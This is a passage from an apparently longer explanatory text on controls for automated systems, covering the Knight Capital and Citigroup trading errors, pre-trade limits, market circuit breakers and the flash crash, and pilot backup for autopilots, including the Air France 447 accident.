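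At about 8.01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began sending a group of Knight's staff e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent a continuous stream of small orders to the exchanges. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS.

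The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened. However, their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

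Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers also still had the old code, and more incoming orders switched on Power Peg.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

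### Which checks would have stopped Knight

A size check on each order would not have helped, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight's price check blocked orders more than 9.5 per cent away from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that customers had sent before the opening, including these 212.

A cap on the total would have worked. Knight built up its unwanted positions at an average rate of:

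($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate, an automatic stop at the account's existing $2 million limit would have triggered after about 0.8 seconds. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the value of its positions, so a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000. The stop might have taken several seconds to trigger, because only one server was faulty at first, but the loss would have been nearly the same.

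A $2 million cap might have been too low for everyday use, since the account also held positions from normal business. The exact level mattered little, though, because even a $100 million cap would have taken effect after about 40 seconds and limited the loss to around $7 million.

The SEC also describes a simpler safeguard, comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. Once the router has bought all 500 shares a customer asked for, any further purchase for that customer must be an error. This check does not require anyone to decide how much exposure is too much, and it would have caught the fault almost at once.

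A kill switch would have limited the loss only if someone had used it promptly. If positions and losses had grown at their average rate, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted positions and a loss of about $50 million. But staff would have had a reason to hesitate, because SMARS handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares and switching it off would have interrupted service to customers. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

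By August 2012 the Market Access Rule had been fully in force for eight months. Knight had reviewed its controls to prepare for the rule, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live prices, and had responded by fixing that particular problem. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it had the necessary technology.

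### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London broker had far more of the required controls. Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated its error, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms.

On the morning of a British public holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had separate fields for value and quantity, and the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field, which took units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

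The trader checked the size in a field that normally showed the order's value. The price feed for that field was unavailable, so the software had substituted a price of −1, and the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which stopped an order and could not be overridden by the trader, and soft blocks, which displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. The basket produced 711 messages in a single pop-up window, 65 for hard blocks and the rest warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader dismissed all the warnings at once without reading to the end. One warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the basket's total value, but it showed only that the total could not be found because market data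 was missing. A second window then displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The remaining orders went to a program designed to sell them gradually over the day. This is what happened to the $444 billion:

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
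| Rejected by the selling program because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | 283 in part | $1.4 billion |

The controls and the cancellation kept 99.7 per cent of the mistaken order out of the market, but the remainder was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and one broad index fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million. The gradual selling program also limited the damage, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. It sold about $1.7 million of shares a second, roughly two-thirds of the rate at which Knight's positions had grown.

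Citigroup had two separate groups monitoring algorithmic trading, as RTS 6 requires, but the trader discovered the error and neither group stopped the order. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds and did not pass them on. When prices fell, it telephoned colleagues and searched the news to find out why. The second, independent team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

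The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had not introduced it in London. Another control, which suspended selling in a stock if its price moved too far, had lost much of its effect. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The FCA found that the original threshold would have suspended more orders.

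An earlier incident at the same broker shows that a firm can also disable a control without realising it. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May 2021 a single customer order generated 1,066,493 smaller orders at about 600 a second, which implies that the fault ran for around half an hour. An exchange noticed the fault, but according to the PRA, Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because it relied on alerts from the disabled control. The monitoring and the control were therefore not independent, like the alarm and trip that share a sensor in the earlier reactor example.

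### Hard blocks, warnings and false stops

Citigroup's error is strong evidence for hard blocks. The blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, while the trader dismissed every warning. But a hard block has to be set above the largest order the firm might legitimately send, so it misses a wide range of smaller errors. After the incident, the London desk adopted a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket. This would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order, but it would allow a basket worth $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup sold by mistake.

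A smaller mistake of the same kind could therefore still get through. A trader who meant to sell $500,000 of shares and typed 500,000 into the quantity field would create a basket worth about $3.8 billion, just under the limit. Citigroup also lowered its hard block on each stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, which would stop some of these orders but not necessarily all. Below the hard limits, a firm has to rely on warnings or on slower controls that respond to the market.

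Warnings fail when traders see too many of them. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a Citigroup trader closed a similar pop-up and later said that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. If a desk sees ten warnings a day, or about 2,500 a year, and only one of those 2,500 concerns a real error, a trader who dismisses them all unread will be wrong once a year. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders were right to dismiss warnings.

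Turning all those warnings into hard blocks would be impractical. If a risk officer took five minutes to review each one, the desk would need about 200 hours of review a year, and customers would have to wait during each review. Prices can also move while an order is on hold. The movement is as likely to help the firm as to hurt it, so the average cost of a short delay may be small, but the firm meanwhile carries a risk it was trying to remove.

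Blocking only part of a transaction can do harm. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move them from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the €20 million limit for a single order. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, but they did not see that the exchange had also rejected the sale. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next day. Citigroup's systems did not treat the two orders as linked, so the purchase could go ahead without the sale.

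The fear of false stops also influences how firms set their limits. When the SEC proposed its rule, some commenters worried that checks for duplicate orders would reject genuine orders that happened to look alike. The agency replied that the checks need only be "reasonably designed", and that brokers should consider each customer's usual trading pattern. A firm may loosen a control whenever it becomes inconvenient but have no equal incentive to tighten it afterwards, as happened with Citigroup's price-movement threshold.

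A limit's effectiveness also depends on who can change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. They did not have the approval that the firm's policy required, and did not know they needed it. Under ESMA's guidance, a limit that traders can override, or avoid by splitting an order, is not a hard block. RTS 6 lets a firm send a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after the risk team has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

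ESMA recommends that warnings require traders to do more than click, such as entering the order details again. This would probably have worked at Citigroup. If the second window had asked for the total value of the basket, the trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have compared that with $196 billion and refused to continue. The method takes a few seconds per order, so a firm can use it only for warnings that are fairly rare, which is another reason to cut the number of warnings. A good arrangement would have a few hard blocks on total values, set as low as normal business permits, and a small number of warnings below them that traders cannot dismiss without thinking.

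### How well firms comply now

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) found that all ten of the principal trading firms it covered, which trade with their own money, had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them at the point where Knight had no adequate check, on the server through which orders leave the firm, so an order that failed a check could not get out.

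The weaknesses were mainly in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for them, had outdated policies, or had compliance staff who did not understand the technology well enough to challenge the traders. Some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. Some firms kept lists of algorithms without recording who was allowed to operate each one, which could delay staff when they need to find and stop a faulty program.

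These results are encouraging, but they are based mostly on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Knight had also assessed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. A more demanding test would be to send deliberately faulty orders through a copy of a firm's systems and check the output. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems only one at a time, which could not reveal gaps between them. The review also covered only ten firms and no large banks like Citigroup, whose many linked systems make such gaps more likely.

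ESMA's briefing of February 2026 covers a wider range of firms. It draws on a joint exercise by national regulators in 2024, prompted by the sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022. The regulators found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding, but it sets out what national regulators should look for.

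Several of its recommendations address the failures at Knight and Citigroup. When a program divides a large order, the firm should apply its limits both to the whole order and to each piece, and should check that the pieces do not add up to more than the original. Firms should count how often each control is triggered and use the counts when reviewing its level. They should test controls before using them and again after any event suggesting that one has stopped working as intended. The independent team that monitors trading should have the authority to challenge the trader, so in ESMA's view neither the head of the trading desk nor the IT department can fill this role. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

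The briefing also covers AI, which neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on the subject, does not currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is reviewed every year. ESMA therefore mainly applies the existing rules. It recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining any part that learns from data, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Because compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable.

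Firms should also take AI into account when they set pre-trade controls, even if the AI only produces a trading signal and a conventional program places the orders. A cap on total value works the same way however the firm generates its orders, so it needs less adaptation than the rules on testing. Limits based on a firm's usual trading pattern, such as duplicate checks and message limits, are more sensitive to changes in the AI. If a retrained model starts to trade much more often, these limits may block legitimate orders, and the firm must then decide whether to raise them or find out why the model has changed.

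## Halting a whole market

A firm's pre-trade controls check only that firm's orders. If 100 firms each sell $50 million of shares in the same minute, every order may pass its own firm's limits, yet together the firms need buyers for $5 billion of shares. The firms' controls can also make a sell-off worse. A market maker usually programs its system to stop when prices move abnormally, which protects the firm but removes a buyer when sellers need one. Exchanges therefore also have circuit breakers, which stop trading for everyone.

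### Market-wide circuit breakers

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the usual justification, that a halt lets brokers contact their clients and obtain new instructions or more collateral. It also gives the objections that a halt traps people who need to sell and that traders who expect one may sell sooner. In 1987 some of the countries with the strictest breakers, including France and Switzerland, had some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against breakers, because it comes from a few countries that differ in many other ways, but it suggests that halts cannot stop a fall that lasts for days.

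The first thresholds were set in points of the Dow Jones index, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls were enough to reach them. On 27 October 1997 a 350-point fall stopped trading for half an hour. Prices fell faster after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day when the fall reached 550 points, only about 7 per cent. The exchanges then changed to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017), reports that the thresholds are now falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes after 3.25 p.m., and the third closes the market for the day.

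### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading in the flash crash. The Dow's deepest fall that day was just over 9 per cent, and under the rules of the time even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading after 2.30 p.m.

Share prices had been falling all day on news of the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 traded in Chicago. The timeline below, in New York time, mostly follows the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which CFTC and SEC staff completed in September 2010.

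| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | A mutual-fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, start selling too, and the E-Mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases are only about 200; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
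| 2.45:28 | The exchange's software pauses the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2.45 to 3.00 | Many firms' systems stop quoting individual shares, some of which trade at absurd prices before recovering |

The fund company had set its program to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 2,700 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 90,000, it would sell 8,100, even though no new buyers had appeared. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken account of price and time as well as volume, and had lasted more than five hours.

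By 2.45 there were almost no buyers left. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, several traders' sales of 1,100 E-Mini contracts pushed the price down by 12.75 points in about half a second. The sales, worth roughly $58 million, moved the price of 500 of America's largest companies by 1.2 per cent. The exchange's software then paused trading because stop orders, which become sales once the price falls to a set level, could have pushed it down further. After the pause, the E-Mini rose by more than 40 points.

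Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has happened, but it gave trading programs time to submit new buy orders while the selling eased. A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the fall ended at the moment of the pause, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Individual shares had no such common pause. The New York Stock Exchange could switch a share to slower, manual trading, but other venues continued to trade it electronically. In an example from CME Group, New York slowed trading in shares of the consulting company Accenture at 2.46:10, and 104 seconds later they traded elsewhere for one cent. Such prices came from token offers that market makers had posted only to meet a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept.

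That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. Someone who had bought at a 59 per cent discount kept the shares. Firms had a good reason to stay out of the market during the crash, because nobody knew then what the cut-off would be. A firm that bought cheap shares and sold others to balance the risk might have found later that only half of the transaction stood.

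### Who caused it

Staff at the two regulators gave most weight to the fund company's sale. Chilton (2010), one of the CFTC's commissioners, said in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", because nervous markets and a shortage of buyers had made the sale dangerous. The sale also doesn't fully explain the fall in price, because the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its low and sold the other 40,000 while it was recovering.

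High-frequency traders were the other obvious suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) examined the exchange's records of every E-Mini transaction and found that these traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. They never held more than a few thousand contracts, so they could not have absorbed the sale, and they sold quickly when prices moved against them. Their trading probably sped up the fall without starting it.

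In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. At times on the day of the crash, his false orders made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell E-Minis. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing, but not to causing the crash. He had switched off his main program at about 2.40, just before the steepest fall. His orders may therefore have helped discourage buyers earlier in the afternoon, but they do not explain the collapse.

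According to the first two accounts, the crash could have happened without anyone breaking a rule or any software failing. A limit on order size would not have helped, because the fund company's program sent its orders in small pieces.

### Limit up-limit down

In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A completed trade triggered the pause, so one mistyped order could stop trading in a sound company's shares. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

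The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the calculation. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band extends 5 per cent either side of it, and for most other shares above $3 it extends 10 per cent. Suppose that a large company's reference price is $25:

$25 ± (5% × $25) = $23.75 to $26.25

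If heavy selling pushes the lowest offer down to $23.75, the share enters a limit state. Trading can continue at $23.75 but not below it. Normal trading resumes if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their offers. Otherwise the share's main exchange stops trading on every venue for five minutes, then restarts it with an auction that sets a single price for the accumulated orders.

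The band moves with gradual price changes. If bad news lowers the five-minute average to $24.60, the band shifts to $23.37 to $25.83, and a trade at $23.50 becomes possible. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent, and at most once every 30 seconds.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, and 11.1 per cent of them became pauses, so in most cases 15 seconds was enough for buyers or sellers to return. The number of pauses rose 22.5 per cent to 10,763, or about 43 a day. The committee saw no need to adjust the bands, though its members are the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, which run the plan.

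Moise and Flaherty compared the plan's first months with the period when the simpler breakers were in use. Pauses became rarer for large companies and more common for other shares. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier band, which suggests that many pauses interrupted price moves caused by a brief shortage of orders rather than by news. But the exchanges cancelled no fewer trades than before, although one of the plan's purposes was to prevent trades that would need cancelling. The study compares only before and after, so calmer or rougher markets could account for some of the differences.

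### 24 August 2015

The new system had its hardest test on the morning of Monday, August 24, when fears about China's economy sent American shares down sharply. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives a total of 1,278 pauses across 471 securities, an average of 2.7 each, so trading often paused again after it restarted.

Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the shares in the baskets had no current price. The New York Stock Exchange opened its shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9.35, five minutes after the official opening, it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC staff summary reproduced in Hedge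 Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The E-Mini, the usual guide to the market's direction, had also been at its limit from 9.25 to 9.30.

Late openings were only part of the cause. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, although Nasdaq had opened its shares on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy compared funds that paused with similar funds that did not, and found that a surge in trading and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers together explained much of the difference.

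The delays also distorted the index that triggers the market-wide breaker. The official S&P 500 took each share's price only from its main exchange, and used Friday's close for New York-listed shares that had not yet opened there. It therefore showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent, while a fund holding the same shares fell 7.8 per cent. An index based on current prices would probably have fallen more than 7 per cent, triggering a 15-minute halt across the whole market.

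Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) attributes part of the disorder to exchanges pausing and restarting trading in different ways. At the time, if the main exchange could not reopen a share within ten minutes, other venues could resume trading without it. Under a change the SEC approved in January 2017, they have to wait for the main exchange's reopening auction.

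### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders do so, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. The best-known example is from China in January 2016, where the circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The breaker lasted four trading days. The American breaker, with more widely spaced thresholds, had very different results in March 2020.

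| Date | First halt | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | 1.12 p.m. | Reached 7 per cent in about six minutes and closed |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 9.42 a.m. | Reached 7 per cent in about two minutes and closed |
| US, 9 March 2020 | 9.34 a.m. | Ended the day down 7.6 per cent |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 9.35 a.m. | Ended the day down 9.5 per cent |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 9.30 a.m. | Ended the day down 12.0 per cent |
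| US, 18 March 2020 | 12.56 p.m. | Ended the day down 5.2 per cent |

After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, so even those who thought shares were cheap had a reason to sell. In the United States the next threshold was six points away, and reaching it would have brought only another 15-minute pause. But the breaker did not cause all of the selling in China. The index that triggered it lost about a fifth of its value that January, and more than two-fifths of that fall came after the authorities had suspended the breaker.

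A working group of American exchanges and trading firms studied the March 2020 halts and found no significant magnet effect. It recommended keeping the thresholds, and the SEC made the circuit breaker permanent in 2022. The halt of 16 March came one second after the opening, so it offers little evidence of how traders behave as the market nears a threshold.

Studies of single shares have produced conflicting results. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed as Chinese shares neared their daily limits, but it also cites research on the Tehran exchange that found a magnet effect, which was stronger among institutions than among other investors. The SEC has described tests of limit up-limit down by the consultancy Cornerstone, in which trading conditions worsened about as much around limit states as around other large price moves.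 This could mean that the bands did no harm, or that traders had anticipated them. The effect of breakers is hard to isolate because they operate only on bad days, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without one.

Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by building a mathematical model of a market with a breaker. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. The model assumes that traders know exactly where the threshold is and what will follow, an assumption that fits China in 2016 better than a sudden crash like the one in 2010. On balance, the magnet effect seems real, but its importance depends heavily on how far apart the thresholds are and how long a halt keeps people from trading.

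### Designing a pause

The right length for a halt depends on whether programs or people have to respond. Five seconds can be enough if trading programs have briefly withdrawn. People need minutes to judge whether news justifies a new price, and even then they may go on selling for good reasons. South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes after an 8 per cent fall, and on 6 November it did so for the tenth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A circuit breaker cannot remove the worries about technology shares that were behind that day's selling, so ten halts in a year do not show that it failed.

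Korea also has a narrower measure, the "sidecar", which suspends only program trading. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the exchange used it for five minutes on 23 November, for the second session in a row. It applies once index futures have been down at least 5 per cent for a minute. The New York Stock Exchange abandoned its own restriction on program trading in 2007. The sidecar lets people keep trading, but it also stops programs that would have bought.

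A pause on one venue has to apply on the others, or sellers will go to the venues that are still open, as they did with Accenture shares. How trading restarts matters as much, because an auction collects orders from both sides before anyone trades, whereas an immediate return to continuous trading may leave the first seller with almost no buyers.

At night there may be too few traders for a good auction. In its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the SEC approved price bands for American share trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., due to start on 6 December 2026. The bands are based on a share's closing price and its price at 7.45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower of the two prices, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher. A share that closed at $50 and traded at $52 at 7.45 p.m. could move between $40 and $62.40.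 Trading does not pause automatically when the price reaches a limit. The main exchange may halt trading in the share if it sees a need, but the share then stays closed until the overnight session ends. The exchanges will use the first results to design permanent rules.

All of these remedies depend on shares being able to go untraded for a while. Investors may lose money while they wait, but the companies they own carry on as before. An airliner at cruising speed covers about 200 kilometres in 15 minutes, and a pilot or autopilot has to control it throughout. Disconnecting the autopilot gives the aircraft to the pilots at once, in whatever state the automation has left it. Regulators can ground a fleet, as they did with the 737 MAX, but aircraft already in the air must still be flown to a landing.

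## Deciding what pilots must be able to do

If an autopilot fails, the pilots are its backup, and aviation authorities take this into account when they certify an aircraft. The MCAS case showed that a failure's severity class can be wrong if it relies on the crew and pilots notice the fault later, or respond differently, than assumed.

### Reaction times, alerts and training

FAA guidance sets how long test pilots wait before responding to a simulated autopilot malfunction. In cruise, they wait three seconds after recognising the fault. On approach, when an airline pilot should be more attentive, they wait one second. The four seconds in the MCAS case consisted of one second to recognise the movement and three to react.

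The take-off rules account for the delay by requiring extra runway. The distance required for abandoning a take-off at the last speed at which the aircraft can still stop includes two extra seconds of travel at that speed. At 150 knots, or 77 metres a second, this adds 154 metres.

A few seconds is a reasonable estimate of the time a crew needs to recognise an obvious fault, such as a dead engine, but a confusing one may take a minute. Alerting rules are meant to shorten this time. On airliners, a "warning" requires immediate action and a "caution" requires action later, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. Designers must also minimise false alerts. Even so, one broken sensor can set off several alerts at once, and the crew then has to work out what they have in common.

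Training can also make pilots look quicker than they are. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them stalls, wind shear and engine failures. Most pilots coped adequately when the events came as they had in training, but responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came as a surprise. An airline that tests its pilots only on expected emergencies will therefore overestimate how well they handle real ones.

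### Why airliners have two pilots

A manufacturer has to show that its proposed minimum crew can manage the workload. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists the crew's tasks on a large aircraft, which include controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, communicating and making command decisions. A sufficiently automated airliner might pass with one pilot. However, according to EASA, a separate European operating rule requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. One of the main reasons for the rule is that a large aircraft carries more people.

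The second pilot's value also appears in the "1 per cent rule", which aviation doctors use to decide who is fit to fly. It accepts a pilot whose risk of sudden incapacitation is up to about 1 per cent a year, which is roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that incapacitation is dangerous only in about a tenth of the flight, near the ground, and that the other pilot will then fail to save the aircraft one time in 100:

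1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour

This matches the limit for catastrophic failures. With one pilot and no automatic substitute, incapacitation at any point in the flight would be fatal, and the risk would be a thousand times the limit.

American accident data for 1980 to 1989, which Rutten and colleagues cite, also support having a second pilot. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, all with a single pilot, and 32 deaths. Lone pilots who became incapacitated but recovered may never have reported it, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, but the 51 safe landings are still good evidence.

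### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the work left to people harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but people still have to do the parts that designers don't know how to automate, which are often the most difficult. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

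Most of Bainbridge's examples came from process plants. She noted that people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who spends years monitoring may be a novice again when the automation fails. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, and an operator who takes over at short notice lacks a picture of what the process has been doing. The situations that call for a takeover are usually abnormal, so they require more skill than the everyday work that the machine has taken over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

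Automated airliners crash much less often than the aircraft they replaced, but automation can prevent many accidents and still make its own rare failures harder for pilots to handle. The argument that it does depends on whether pilots' skill and attention decline when they rely on automation, and researchers have tested both in simulators.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. In a 2014 study of 16 pilots in a 747 simulator, Casner and colleagues found that instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even in pilots who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising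 instrument failures. Both results can be true if hand-flying becomes less precise but remains adequate, while the thinking that goes with it deteriorates more.

Attention holds up less well under automation. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots on a simulated flight. The pilots watched speed and altitude closely but often missed changes in what the autopilot was set to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied 40 volunteers in a simpler simulation. An automatic monitor handled faults in the engine readings, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed while doing two other tasks. They caught 82 per cent when the monitor's reliability varied but only 33 per cent when it was constant. With no other tasks to do, they caught failures efficiently even when reliability was constant. This suggests that the problem is partly how people divide limited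 attention, and that telling them to be more vigilant will help little.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the fly-by-wire computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. The captain had left the cockpit for a planned rest a few minutes earlier. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

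The crew could have survived the original fault by keeping the nose and engine thrust at their usual cruise settings, and the airspeed readings were correct again after about a minute. But the BEA, France's accident investigator, found in 2012 that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. The warning later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data used to trigger it. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid again and the warning restarted. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already falling, and got no clear account of what had happened.

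The BEA criticised the assumption that a crew will first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and choose the right procedure. A bad enough surprise can leave the crew unable to do any of these things, which the bureau called a "common failure mode". Like two safety trips that share a sensor, two pilots reading the same misleading instruments are not independent.

The accident fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but it is only one flight. The BEA also studied 13 other cases in which A330s and A340s lost their airspeed readings. All of those aircraft landed safely, although few of the crews seem to have carried out the official procedure. Most crews can evidently cope with this fault, but not every crew can be relied on to do so.

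Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls and in manual flying with unreliable airspeed. This training addresses the gap the BEA found, but it cannot cover every fault because, as Bainbridge pointed out, instructors can simulate only the faults that someone has thought of.

### One pilot awake in cruise

Long flights carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other slept. EASA commissioned research on the idea from a group that included NLR and DLR, the Dutch and German aerospace centres. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) reports the group's findings on whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots awake.

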